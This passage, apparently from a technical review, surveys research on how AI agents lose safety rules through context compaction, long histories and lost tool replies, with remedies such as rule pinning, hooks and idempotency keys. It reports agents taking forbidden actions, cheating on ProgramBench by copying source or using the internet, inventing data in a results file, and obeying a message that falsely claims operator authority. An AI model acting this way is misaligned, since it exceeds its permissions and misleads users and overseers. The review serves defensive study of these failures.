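Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, took the loss of the rule as given and studied what follows from it. They work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, and their simulated environment, FORGE-BENCH, varies three factors independently:

- **Goal pressure:** the system prompt adds urgency, such as a closing release window, without granting any further permission.
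- **Missing rules:** after a fixed turn, the scaffold replaces the history with a progress summary that leaves out the prohibitions.
- **Unsafe opportunity:** once the agent has done the permitted steps, the environment offers a tool that performs the forbidden action. The permitted course stays open.

The agent's tool calls actually change the environment's state, and the oracle counts a violation only if an unauthorised effect occurs. It does not count forbidden actions that the agent only considers, or attempts that a guard blocks. This measure is stricter than ConstraintRot's.

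The main experiment crossed all three factors in six domains, including mailbox triage and software releases, with five models and five repetitions, for 1,200 trajectories (complete runs). The other 600 of the 1,800 trajectories belong to three follow-up experiments. Averaged over the two levels of pressure, with 300 runs in each row, the violation rates were:

| Rules | Forbidden action | Violations |
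|---|---|---|
| In view | Unavailable | 0% |
| In view | Available | 9.3% |
| Missing | Unavailable | 0% |
| Missing | Available | 55.0% |

Pressure made less difference. When the rules were missing and the action was available, pressure raised the rate from 49% to 61%, although it made one of the five models slightly safer.

Ying and colleagues present the combination of missing rules and an available action as their central finding. The need for an available action follows from their definitions, because a forbidden effect cannot occur if no forbidden action is executable. The 600 runs without an opportunity therefore had to show zero forbidden effects, whatever the agents did. The informative comparison is between the two rows in which the action was available, 9.3% and 55%.

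The zeros are still a useful warning because they look exactly like good behaviour. Ying and colleagues also recorded whether an agent skipped a required check, confirmation or wait. Agents did so in 30.6% of the 1,200 runs, nearly twice the 16.1% that ended in a violation. Ying and colleagues explain that in many of the additional runs, the agent had no forbidden action available. In dependable computing terms, the missing rule is an error in the agent's state, and it becomes a failure only if the agent can take an action that the rule forbade.

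A compaction test needs a forbidden action that the agent can still execute after compaction removes the rule. If a developer removes the delete tool from the test environment as a precaution, the test will show no violations, even when the summariser drops the rule. A simulated delete tool that acts on a simulated mailbox is safe and still lets the test detect violations. The tester should also log when the action became available and count skipped confirmations separately as near misses. An enforced check that blocks the forbidden action prevents it whether or not the summary keeps the rule.

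Removing a rule while the forbidden action remains available may not be enough to cause a violation. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports 90 trials with five models in which workload could push rules out of the context or damage them. The models proposed no unsafe actions. The final request in those trials was neutral, such as "finish repository maintenance", whereas ConstraintRot's last message asks for what the rule forbids. This probably explains much of the difference in results, since an agent with no rule against deleting release files still needs a reason to delete them. Zero in 90 is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would be serious for an agent that runs thousands of times a day.

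In *The Missing Boundary*, agents broke rules they could see in 28 of 300 runs (9.3%). The published rates for each model and domain show that all 28 were in one domain, artifact recovery. Each model did each domain ten times with the rules missing and the action available, so if a model has more than ten violations in a domain, the excess must come from runs in which it could see the rules. Only artifact recovery has any excess. In this domain, the agent looks for a missing file, may use only its own project's resources, and must report the task as blocked if the documented checks fail. With the rule in view, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M2.7 went outside the project in 28 of their 30 runs, while the other two models never did.

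### Restoring the rules

The follow-up experiments covered ten new domains, including procurement, refunds and account security. Agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs in which pressure was applied, the rules were missing and the forbidden action was available. The rate ranged from 30% for hy4-preview, a Tencent model, to 92% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 20% to 100% across domains. When Ying and colleagues repeated all 250 runs with the original instructions left in the context and everything else unchanged, the agents committed no violations.

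Those repeated runs changed two things at once, since the agents had both the rules and an uncompacted history. The final experiment separates the two in four domains. The violation rate was 0% with the full history, 0% in 100 new runs with a summary that included the rules, and 87% with a summary that left them out. Compaction by itself caused no violations in this experiment, which agrees with Chen's result for a summary with the rule restored.

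The 87% figure comes from 100 runs that Ying and colleagues reused from the earlier experiment instead of running the condition again. Those runs cover the four domains with the highest violation rates of the ten, so the figure is the top end of the 62% result, and a fresh set of domains would very likely give a lower rate. The contrast with 0% is still sound, because the 0% comes from new runs, which could have produced violations but didn't.

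The experimenters wrote the omission into the summaries themselves rather than using summaries produced by compaction software. In the production-rollback task, the operator asks the agent to prepare a rollback plan, forbids it to execute a rollback, and tells it to wait for the release owner if a staged check fails. The shortened summary reads: "Objective: recover the production API after a failed deployment." It also states that the staged check failed and that a direct rollback target is available, but it omits the prohibition and the word "prepare". An agent that rolls back production after reading this summary is following the instructions in its context.

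The summary lost two safeguards at once: the rules and the description of the job as preparing a plan. The same problem arises with "suggest" in Yue's request. The 100% violation rate in that domain reflects both losses, and a summary that kept the narrower job description might have produced far fewer violations. However, the summary with the rules restored keeps the broader objective, and agents that read it still asked for approval. An explicit prohibition was therefore enough to stop them from acting without approval, even with the broader objective.

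FORGE-BENCH measures the consequence of losing a rule but not how often rules are lost, because the experimenters choose the runs in which the loss happens.

### How often rules survive

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many safety rules survive compaction. They gave several compactors 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for real coding agents and published on GitHub, and told the compactors to keep every safety rule word for word. Claude Code's compaction command, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, retained 53% of the safety rules when it had to halve the text, and 10% after five successive rounds. In a single round, it retained 39% when it had to cut the text to a quarter of its original length, and 24% at a tenth. GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 retained between 45% and 52% at half length.

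These results are poor for models that were explicitly told to preserve the rules, though part of the loss may come from the scoring. Zerhoudi and colleagues cut off any output that exceeded its length limit before counting the surviving rules, so a rule near the end of an overlong summary would have been lost even if the model had copied it. The scoring was also biased in the opposite direction, because it used an automatic keyword check to decide whether a rule had survived. Human annotators judged that 28% of the rules that passed this check had been weakened, mostly by losing a qualifier. Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" becomes an instruction to clean up when appropriate.

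The experiment's instructions came from files such as CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code treats specially. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reloads the file at the root of a project after compaction, while instructions in subfolders and rules tied to particular files go into the summary with everything else. The 53% and 10% are therefore good evidence about how a language model summarises, but they don't measure how often Claude Code users lose the rules in their main instruction file.

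Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested rules in the conversation itself at a more realistic length than ConstraintRot. They inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and compactors retained 17% of the rules on average. In histories of agents using tools, retention reached roughly 90% at 10,000 tokens and then declined with length. Many of these histories were separate sessions joined together, which could make a summariser more willing to discard an old instruction even though the sessions were on similar topics. But no compactor kept more than 28.6% of 126 rules that had occurred naturally in coding tasks.

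Their simulated inbox is a check on ConstraintRot's central result. The summary kept the user's rule in 25 of 100 sessions, although the compaction prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences. Unapproved deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the rule (37%) and 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). These rates are close to Chen's 38% and 0%, despite a much longer history and a different model. The 100 sessions share 20 random seeds, so they are not fully independent.

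These rates don't measure how often ordinary sessions lose a rule, because many sessions never compact. Santos-Grueiro examined 1,996 points in published traces from AutoGen and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and the fullest had used about 11% of the available space. Benchmark tasks tend to be short, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that rule loss also occurs in long coding runs and real user sessions.

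A summary can also contain a permission that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared the summaries of two small models with a record of what each task allowed. False permissions appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, often because the summary treated a withdrawn approval as still valid. Chu restored the environment to the moment of compaction and reran the agent with the false sentence replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Chu pooled the 120 runs after seeing the results, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A tester who checks only whether the original rule is still present would miss this error.

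### Pinning rules outside the summary

One remedy is to keep the rules out of compaction, which Chen calls pinning. The scaffold copies each rule into a separate store that is never summarised, then puts the rules back into the context word for word after every summary and checks that they are still there. In ConstraintRot, pinning reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It did not make the agents overcautious. On seven permitted variants of the tasks, such as emailing a colleague, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of requests, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in the full history.

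ConstraintRot makes the scaffold's task easier than it would be in real use, because each session has one rule that the scaffold can quote. In real use, the rules have to be found first. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small language model read every user message and keep a register of standing rules. The register captured 90% to 95% of the rules, whereas the summaries alone had kept 1% to 12%. Because the model reads only user messages, it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened itself.

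Zerhoudi and colleagues instead classify each line of the agent's instructions and pin those that limit its behaviour. Compaction to half length preserved 100% of the rules, but they counted only rules that the classifier had already recognised, so this result is guaranteed whenever the pinned lines fit. Rules can still be lost if the classifier fails to recognise them. Plain statements of fact are especially hard, as "the patient is allergic to penicillin" forbids a prescription without any word like "never". GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62% of rules phrased this way when asked to sort them by type, and 90% when asked whether removing the line would make some action unsafe. In 200 simulated medical cases, the better classifier missed nine of the relevant warnings and preserved 95.5%, compared with 81% for an ordinary summary by Sonnet 4.6.

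Pinned rules also take up space and can exceed the limit. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases in which the rules had too little space. In 25 of them, ordinary pinning continued with an incomplete set of rules and gave no warning. Adding a check before each model call that the complete set fits made the system fail closed, stopping in all 25 cases. Fault injection is a good way to test this check, because the tester can add rules until they exceed the limit and see whether the scaffold stops or drops some without warning.

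An agent may break a rule even when the rule reaches the model intact. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues had the user repeat the prohibition straight after compaction, the inbox agent deleted email without approval in 13 of 100 sessions, down from 30. In at least one of the summaries, the task had already changed from suggesting deletions to making them, and repeating the rule does not correct that. Chu similarly found that adding the true state of approvals to the summary only partly overcame a false approval elsewhere in it.

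Chen's own tests also showed that a later message can cancel a pinned rule by falsely claiming the operator's authority. Such messages raised violations from 0% to 17% in 60 episodes. Marking the rule as one that the conversation could not override lowered the rate to 10%, a difference of about four episodes. Chen concludes that the operator needs a channel outside the text the model reads, because a model cannot reliably distinguish a real instruction from an imitation when both arrive as text.

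Anthropic makes the same distinction in its instructions for Claude Code. It describes CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration", and tells developers to use a hook that runs before the tool call if they must block an action whatever the model decides. The hook needs a condition that software can evaluate. "No email outside this domain" is easy to check, and so is "no deletion before approval" if the scaffold records approvals separately from the conversation. Software can't check a rule such as "don't bother the client with minor details" in this way, so pinning may be the best protection available for rules of that kind.

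## Changing the context limit in long coding runs

In the ConstraintRot and FORGE-BENCH experiments, agents often broke a rule after a summary had dropped it, but the experimenters had arranged for each agent to encounter a forbidden action. Ordinary long tasks may be different. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, by Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, tests agents on coding tasks that can last for hours. It mainly varies the compaction threshold. Every run uses the OpenCode scaffold, so the tools and standard instructions stay the same.

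### Task scores that hide the loss of rules

The agents worked on three benchmarks. On PaperBench, an agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper; on ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its executable file and documentation; and on PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model to score higher on a given test. Salle and colleagues used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each configuration twice, so small differences in score mean little.

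The tested thresholds ranged from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted an average of 28 times per run, GPT-5.4 15 times and Claude Opus 4.6 five times. At the highest, all three averaged two or fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely compacted at any setting, so its results are of little use here.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both have context windows of about a million tokens, and their scores barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex has a 400,000-token window. It scored about 0.60 on PaperBench at compaction thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above but 0.38 at 160,000, while its ProgramBench scores stayed flat. The PostTrainBench scores were too noisy to support a conclusion for any model. Even the highest threshold is only 38% of a million-token window, whereas scaffolds usually compact when the window is 90% to 95% full. The flat scores are therefore evidence about the effect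 of frequent compaction, but not about the effect of compacting a nearly full million-token history.

In the default method, the working model writes the summary. Salle and colleagues also tried clearing old tool outputs, saving a full copy of the history to a file, deleting older reasoning before summarising, and having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary. None of these improved on the default. With either of the last two, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 while Opus 4.6's stayed within the margin of error, so developers can't assume that a compaction method tested on one model will suit another.

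ProgramBench also sets three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program's source or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear once, in the first message, so after compaction they remain in the context only if the summary restates them. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the model was prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary stated. One of the researchers also labelled 110 summaries without seeing Sonnet's verdicts, and most disagreements were over rules that only Sonnet had counted as present, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

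| Model | Summaries missing at least one rule | Summaries missing all three | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 25% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 80% | 2.73 |

Part of the rise from 0.92 to 1.93 probably comes from a change in which models contribute to the average. Opus 4.6 seldom reaches a tenth compaction, so most summaries that late in a run must come from the GPT models, which omit more than one rule from the start. Losses compound, as they did in ConstraintRot, but the pooled average probably exaggerates how fast they compound within a single run.

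Nine in ten of GPT-5.4's compaction summaries lost at least one rule. A tester who lowered the threshold and checked only the task score would still have concluded that compaction was harmless for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

### What an agent can recover from its files

Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the structure of the benchmarks. The goal never changes and the agent's work is on disk, so after compaction the agent can open its source code, run its tests and see what remains to be done. They call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because they mostly test what an agent can recover. The agent can't recover the rule against using the internet this way, because no file contains it.

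People who work with a coding agent keep adding instructions, and many of these exist only in the conversation. To measure how many survive, Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, and extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses varied greatly by type:

| Type of constraint | Example | Lost |
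|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under this condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch this file | 36.8% |

A second judge, from a different model family, measured an overall loss of 24.5% rather than 19% and found the same gap between features and the other two types. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" is a process instruction, one of the two types that compaction drops most often.

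These figures support only part of the explanation, because they measure what the summary contains, not what an agent recovers from disk. A summary that lists finished work will mention features anyway, which may be enough to explain why they survive. A direct test would put the rules in a project file and count violations with and without it. The method that saves the full history to disk comes close to this test because it keeps the rules available, but Salle and colleagues compare the methods by task score, not by rule violations. An agent whose summary omits a rule may also have no reason to look for it on disk.

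### Whether the lost rules led to cheating

The study's main text states that cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules cannot explain why it started. An appendix breaks the timing down by model. It covers the runs that broke a rule on the two ProgramBench tasks and gives the moment of the first violation:

| Model | Before any compaction | After a summary that dropped the rule | After a summary that kept it | Unclear |
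|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The main text is right about Opus 4.6. The first violation usually came in the first 30 or so steps of a run of about 1,400, while all three rules were still in the context, so compaction can't have caused it and pinning the rules would not have prevented it. The cheating could even have contributed to the later loss of the rules, since an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

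The GPT models show the opposite order. Only one of their 21 violating runs broke a rule before the first compaction, and 15 broke a rule after a summary had dropped it. This is weak evidence that losing the rules caused the violations, because these models drop most rules at almost every compaction. Nearly any late violation would follow the loss of the rule it broke, even if the loss didn't cause it.

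Salle and colleagues therefore compared rules that a summary had dropped with rules that it had kept. They took 60 runs with no violation before the first compaction and checked, for each summary and each rule, whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. The agent broke the rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). Every violation was of the internet rule, for which the rates were 1.8% and 0.9%. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropping a rule caused violations.

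This comparison would probably have missed a true doubling of the risk. Detecting a difference between 0.9% and 1.8% with 80% power would take about 2,600 cases in each group, and the summary kept the internet rule in only 351 cases. More data of the same kind would not settle the question, because the summaries that kept the rule probably come disproportionately from Opus 4.6 and those that dropped it from the GPT models. A difference between the models could therefore look like an effect of compaction.

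An experimenter can avoid both problems by restoring the missing rule to the summary, as Chen did in ConstraintRot. Chen's experiment showed that losing a rule can cause a violation when the next request calls for the forbidden action. ProgramBench never asks the agent to download the original source, so the agent has to choose that shortcut itself. The coding study is good evidence of how often long runs lose rules, but it barely measures the resulting harm. To measure that harm, an experimenter could restore the missing rules in a sample of the study's summaries, then continue the runs from the same files with both the original and edited summaries.

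Salle and colleagues also rescored the runs on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the task average regardless of how many times a run had compacted. The new score fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. Runs with more compactions are also longer, which gave their agents more time to cheat, so this result doesn't show how much of the drop compaction caused. The rescoring is still worth copying because violations then lower a score that developers already watch.

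### Why 81% of constraints survive in one study and 17% in another

The 17% average that Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported covers eight compaction set-ups, each tested on three kinds of history. The two that write no summary, one of which keeps the last five turns while the other deletes individual words, retained almost nothing. The four that summarised with open-weight models kept about 9% of the rules on average, and the two that used GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%. But with the same prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's results ranged from 6.7% on chat histories to 98% on research tasks.

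Their test was also harder. They stated each rule only once, in the first message, among unrelated material. The compactors then shortened about 100,000 tokens to well under 1,000, an average reduction of 182 times. The rule's position alone made a large difference. With one open-weight model and histories of tool use, retention was 36% for a rule in the first message, 57% for one in the middle and 80% for one in the last message. The SWE-chat users, by contrast, gave instructions throughout their sessions, usually about the work in progress.

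The two studies also count different things. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints are feature requirements, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues would mostly treat as part of the task. Process instructions and scope exclusions, the SWE-chat types closest to the rules in their study, survived about 64% of the time.

The choice of model matters at least as much as any of this. In the ProgramBench runs, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9% of the rules on average, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 83% for Opus 4.6. The same scaffold and prompt produced rates both below the headline figure of 17% and above the headline figure of 81%, so neither figure is much use for predicting what another agent will lose.

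### Long contexts without compaction

A developer could respond by raising the threshold so that compaction happens less often. The rule then stays in the context, but more and more text separates it from the agent's next action. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this distance by having gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, choose between a response that followed the rule and one that broke it. The model chose the compliant response 46% to 51% of the time with no rule, and 59% to 71% with the rule at the top of a full history of about 100,000 tokens. When the rule came last, after a short summary, the rate was at least 93%, so the distant rule raised compliance by less than half as much as the recent one.

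Context length can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests for agents. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, although the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the model approached its context limit.

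These shifts are poor evidence about safety because the models were also losing the ability to complete any task. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast scored zero on harmless tasks, so its falling refusal rate did not make it more able to help with harmful ones. Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that refusal rate is a good safety measure, and later work supports them. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash harmless factual questions about long documents. Near a model's context limit, refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. A test oracle for long contexts should therefore count forbidden actions, since a refusal may only mean that the model can no longer handle the input.

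*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether 12 models followed standing rules, rather than whether they refused requests, in a simulated server-debugging session. At turn 2, the agent read a policy with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as a ban on bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it always included the incident number.

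The title generalises too far. Most of the decline comes from the bullet-point rule, and Mistral almost never broke the bans on the first person and on the word "however". Qwen 3.5 often failed to end its responses with the required fixed tag. Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any rule at any depth, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no clear trend. All eight rules concern formatting, so the rates may not apply to a rule against deleting files.

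Another explanation for the decline is that a model that has used bullet points once can see them in its earlier responses and may copy them. A required incident number reinforces itself in the same way. Gamage suggests rerunning the late turns with an artificial history that contains no mistakes. This form of branching replay would separate the effect of distance from the effect of earlier mistakes.

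Newer models still overlook distant rules. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built 103 scenarios in which a user sets a safety rule, other harmless conversation follows, and the user later resumes the task. Their oracle checks the agent's actions and the resulting state. The table gives the percentage of runs that completed the task but broke the rule:

| Model | Short history, rule not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule not repeated |
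|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.0 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8 | 0.6 | 9.5 |

A long history or an unrepeated rule did little damage alone, though Qwen-3.6 broke 5.8% of unrepeated rules even in short histories. Together, they made every model break rules more often. This is the strongest evidence that the problem persists in models newer than those of 2025, and it concerns real safety rules and tool actions. However, Shen and colleagues define the problem as including both compaction and growing length, so the figures don't isolate the effect of length.

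Zhu and Yuan (2026) report more reassuring results in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*. They gave seven models everyday constraints on format, style and content. The average share of responses that satisfied both the request and the constraint was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro declined markedly, from 64% to 54%. In a separate test of the other six models at 50 turns, the rate was still 90.3%. These conversations are much shorter than a day of agent work, but the results suggest that only particular models, under particular conditions, follow rules less reliably as a conversation gets longer.

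In 88.6% of the failures Zhu and Yuan examined, the model could still state the constraint correctly when asked. A tester who only asks an agent to repeat its rules will therefore miss most failures of this kind.

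## Late and lost replies from tools

An agent can lose track of its own actions, because a tool may perform an action without the agent receiving the reply. Suppose an agent has to charge a customer $80 for an invoice. It sends the request to a payment service, waits 30 seconds and gets a timeout. The agent would get the same timeout whether the request never arrived, the service charged the customer but the reply got lost, or the service is still working and will charge the customer a minute later.

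It can send the request again, assume that the charge went through, or stop and report that it doesn't know. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of this one decision, work out what each choice leads to. For the payment, the outcomes are:

| Agent's choice | Request never arrived | Charged, reply lost | Charge still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | One charge | Two charges | Two charges |
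| Assume success | No charge | One charge | One charge |
| Stop and report | No charge, unresolved | One charge, unresolved | One charge, unresolved |

A second charge is a safety failure because the user authorised only one. If the agent reports a payment that never happened, it has failed the task and misled the user. The main harm from an unresolved charge is that somebody has to spend time looking it up.

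### Keys, ledgers and reconciliation

Conventional software has three standard remedies. The first is to make operations idempotent, which means that repeating an operation has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but charging a card is not. A payment service can make the charge safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the request. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the original result without charging again. Retrying with the same key therefore produces exactly one charge in every column of the table.

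A key doesn't help if the scaffold crashes and restarts without a record of the request. An action ledger keeps that record on disk. The scaffold writes the charge and its key to the ledger before sending the request, and marks the entry complete when the reply arrives. If it crashes before then, the ledger shows an $80 charge with no result. The scaffold then queries the payment service for a charge with that key and updates the ledger, a step called reconciliation.

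### Replaying recorded outputs through crashes and lost replies

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested these mechanisms by fixed-output replay. Two models produced 96 responses to 24 constructed scenarios, and Xu fed the same responses through several versions of a scaffold. Each response contained a request for one of three operations: adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, or moving a case from one state to the next. The ten fault classes included invalid authorisation, crashes at different moments, lost or delayed replies, duplicate requests and failed disk writes.

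Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, including 4,000 on each without a fault. The oracle was a record in the target system's own database, so it counted what had actually happened there, whatever the scaffold's ledger contained. The full scaffold combined fail-closed authorisation, keys, a ledger and reconciliation:

| Injected fault | Outcome counted | Simpler scaffold | Full scaffold |
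|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated authorisation | Unauthorised effect | 100/100 (fail-open) | 0/100 |
| Crash after the effect, or duplicate request | Repeated effect | 117/200 | 0/200 |
| Lost or delayed reply | Repeated effect | 66/100 | 0/100 |

A much simpler fail-closed scaffold, with no ledger or keys, also blocked all 100 unauthorised effects, and it ran as fast as the fail-open scaffold.

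These counts depend on which scenarios were tested, so they are not failure rates. With recorded outputs and a scripted fault, a scenario ends the same way almost every time, and the 100 authorisation trials cover only six scenarios. The simpler scaffolds repeated 66 effects, made up of all 32 alerts and all 34 ticket operations. They repeated none of the 34 case transitions, because the target rejects a transition if the case has already moved on. A different mix of operations could have given any total from 0 to 100. Repeating a ticket update may also leave the ticket exactly as one update would, whereas repeating an $80 charge does harm.

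The figures for lost and delayed replies come from a supplement that Xu designed after seeing the first results. Xu could not confirm from the logs which fault had taken effect in the original trials, and so classified all 500 on each platform as unknown. The supplement added receipts to confirm each fault.

In another comparison, Xu switched off reconciliation but left the keys and the ledger in place. The scaffold never repeated an effect, but in all 100 trials with a crash after the effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the payment example, the customer has paid once but the ledger entry stays open. This could become a safety failure if somebody guesses that the payment failed and issues a new charge with a new key.

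Removing the ledger and its related functions reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. It also left all 170 effects without a completed ledger entry, but this result is less informative because it is nearly true by definition.

The full scaffold completed 3.0 operations per second on Windows and 42 on Linux, about one-seventh of the fail-open scaffold's 20.6 and 319. This probably exaggerates the slowdown for a live agent, because Xu's trials included no time waiting for a model. On Windows, the full scaffold's median latency was only about 91 milliseconds higher, while the GPT-5.5 agent in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a paper about a guardrail model, took 3.75 seconds per step. The gap at the 95th percentile was about 1.3 seconds, which would be more noticeable.

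The full scaffold's lower availability is harder to dismiss. The scaffold doesn't mark an action complete until it has saved evidence of it, and when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 trials ended unresolved. Because the scaffold saves the evidence after sending the request, this rule can't prevent an unauthorised effect, but it can make a correct $80 charge look unfinished.

### How the model reacts to an error

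Fixed-output replay doesn't show how a model would react to a late or lost reply. In Xu's trials, the simpler scaffolds received the same request again whatever had happened to the reply. A live model might check first, write a different request or give up, and its choice may depend on how the scaffold presents the error.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this dependence on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each error had a correct next action: repeat the call after a temporary failure, change the arguments after a usage error, or stop and tell the user if permission was refused. Normally the error stays inside the tool's result. In other versions, the software added a sentence of guidance or restated the error as a note in a user message, sometimes deleting the failed call from the history. The models always chose the most likely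 next token, so differences between versions came from the delivery, not random sampling.

When a temporary error stayed in the tool result, five of the first six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the error was in a user message, those five almost always repeated the call. The results for refused permission matter more for safety. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error, in 2% when a note replaced the failed call, and in 100% when the same note followed the failed call in a new user message. Stronger wording did not help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped in none of 60 cases when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again" but in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call.

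A tester who injects a refusal should deliver it exactly as the real scaffold would. A mock service that returns the right error in the wrong place could make a safe combination of model and scaffold look unsafe, or hide a real problem.

Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent six tasks that required data from a service that refused access. When the agent received ordinary errors, it wrote a results file with invented data in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with another. When it received the note in a new user message, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. The sample is small, but a false results file could easily mislead a user.

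These experiments used read-only and benchmark tools, and Woo and colleagues did not measure side effects, so "correct" does not account for them. When a failure is temporary, they tell the model that the same call should succeed if repeated. After a timeout on the $80 charge, that guidance could lead to a second charge. They warn about this and recommend such guidance only for calls that are safe to repeat. But their changes raised success after explicit errors on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, by 10 to 14 points, so a developer who looks only at that score has a reason to use the guidance for every tool.

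### Duplicate effects with live models

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, did measure side effects with live models. Nine models carried out tasks such as billing customers and announcing software releases in a simulated environment, and the oracle read a record of every effect. Li attached each fault to a particular write, so every model faced the same one. The table leaves out GPT-4.1, whose runs were incomplete, and gives the percentage of episodes with a duplicate:

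| Injected fault | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Action done, server error returned | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, action done 90 seconds after the request | 56% | about 70% |
| Request delivered twice, no error | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models almost always handled a lost reply correctly because they checked whether the action had happened before retrying. Xu's 66 out of 100 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current agent would charge twice after a lost reply.

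Checking fails when the action is late. The agent looks for the charge, finds nothing and sends another request, and then both charges go through. Among the strongest models, the duplicate rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. Li proves that no amount of checking can remove the problem entirely. Suppose an agent always completes the payment within a time $T$ when the original request never arrived. It must then send a new request by $T$. Now suppose that the original request did arrive but takes effect at a time $\delta > T$. Every check up to $T$ gives the same result as before, so the agent sends the same new request, and the customer pays twice.

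An agent can avoid this problem by waiting, but only if it knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a scaffold that waited two minutes before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When the delay could be anything up to two hours, waiting an hour produced exactly one effect in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li made every service accept them, agents attached a key in 98% of episodes and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Wang and colleagues were concerned that a model might change the key when it rewrites a request. This happened in only 2 of 490 repeated requests after late actions, and both produced duplicates. More of the duplicates occurred because the agent had sent the original request without a key.

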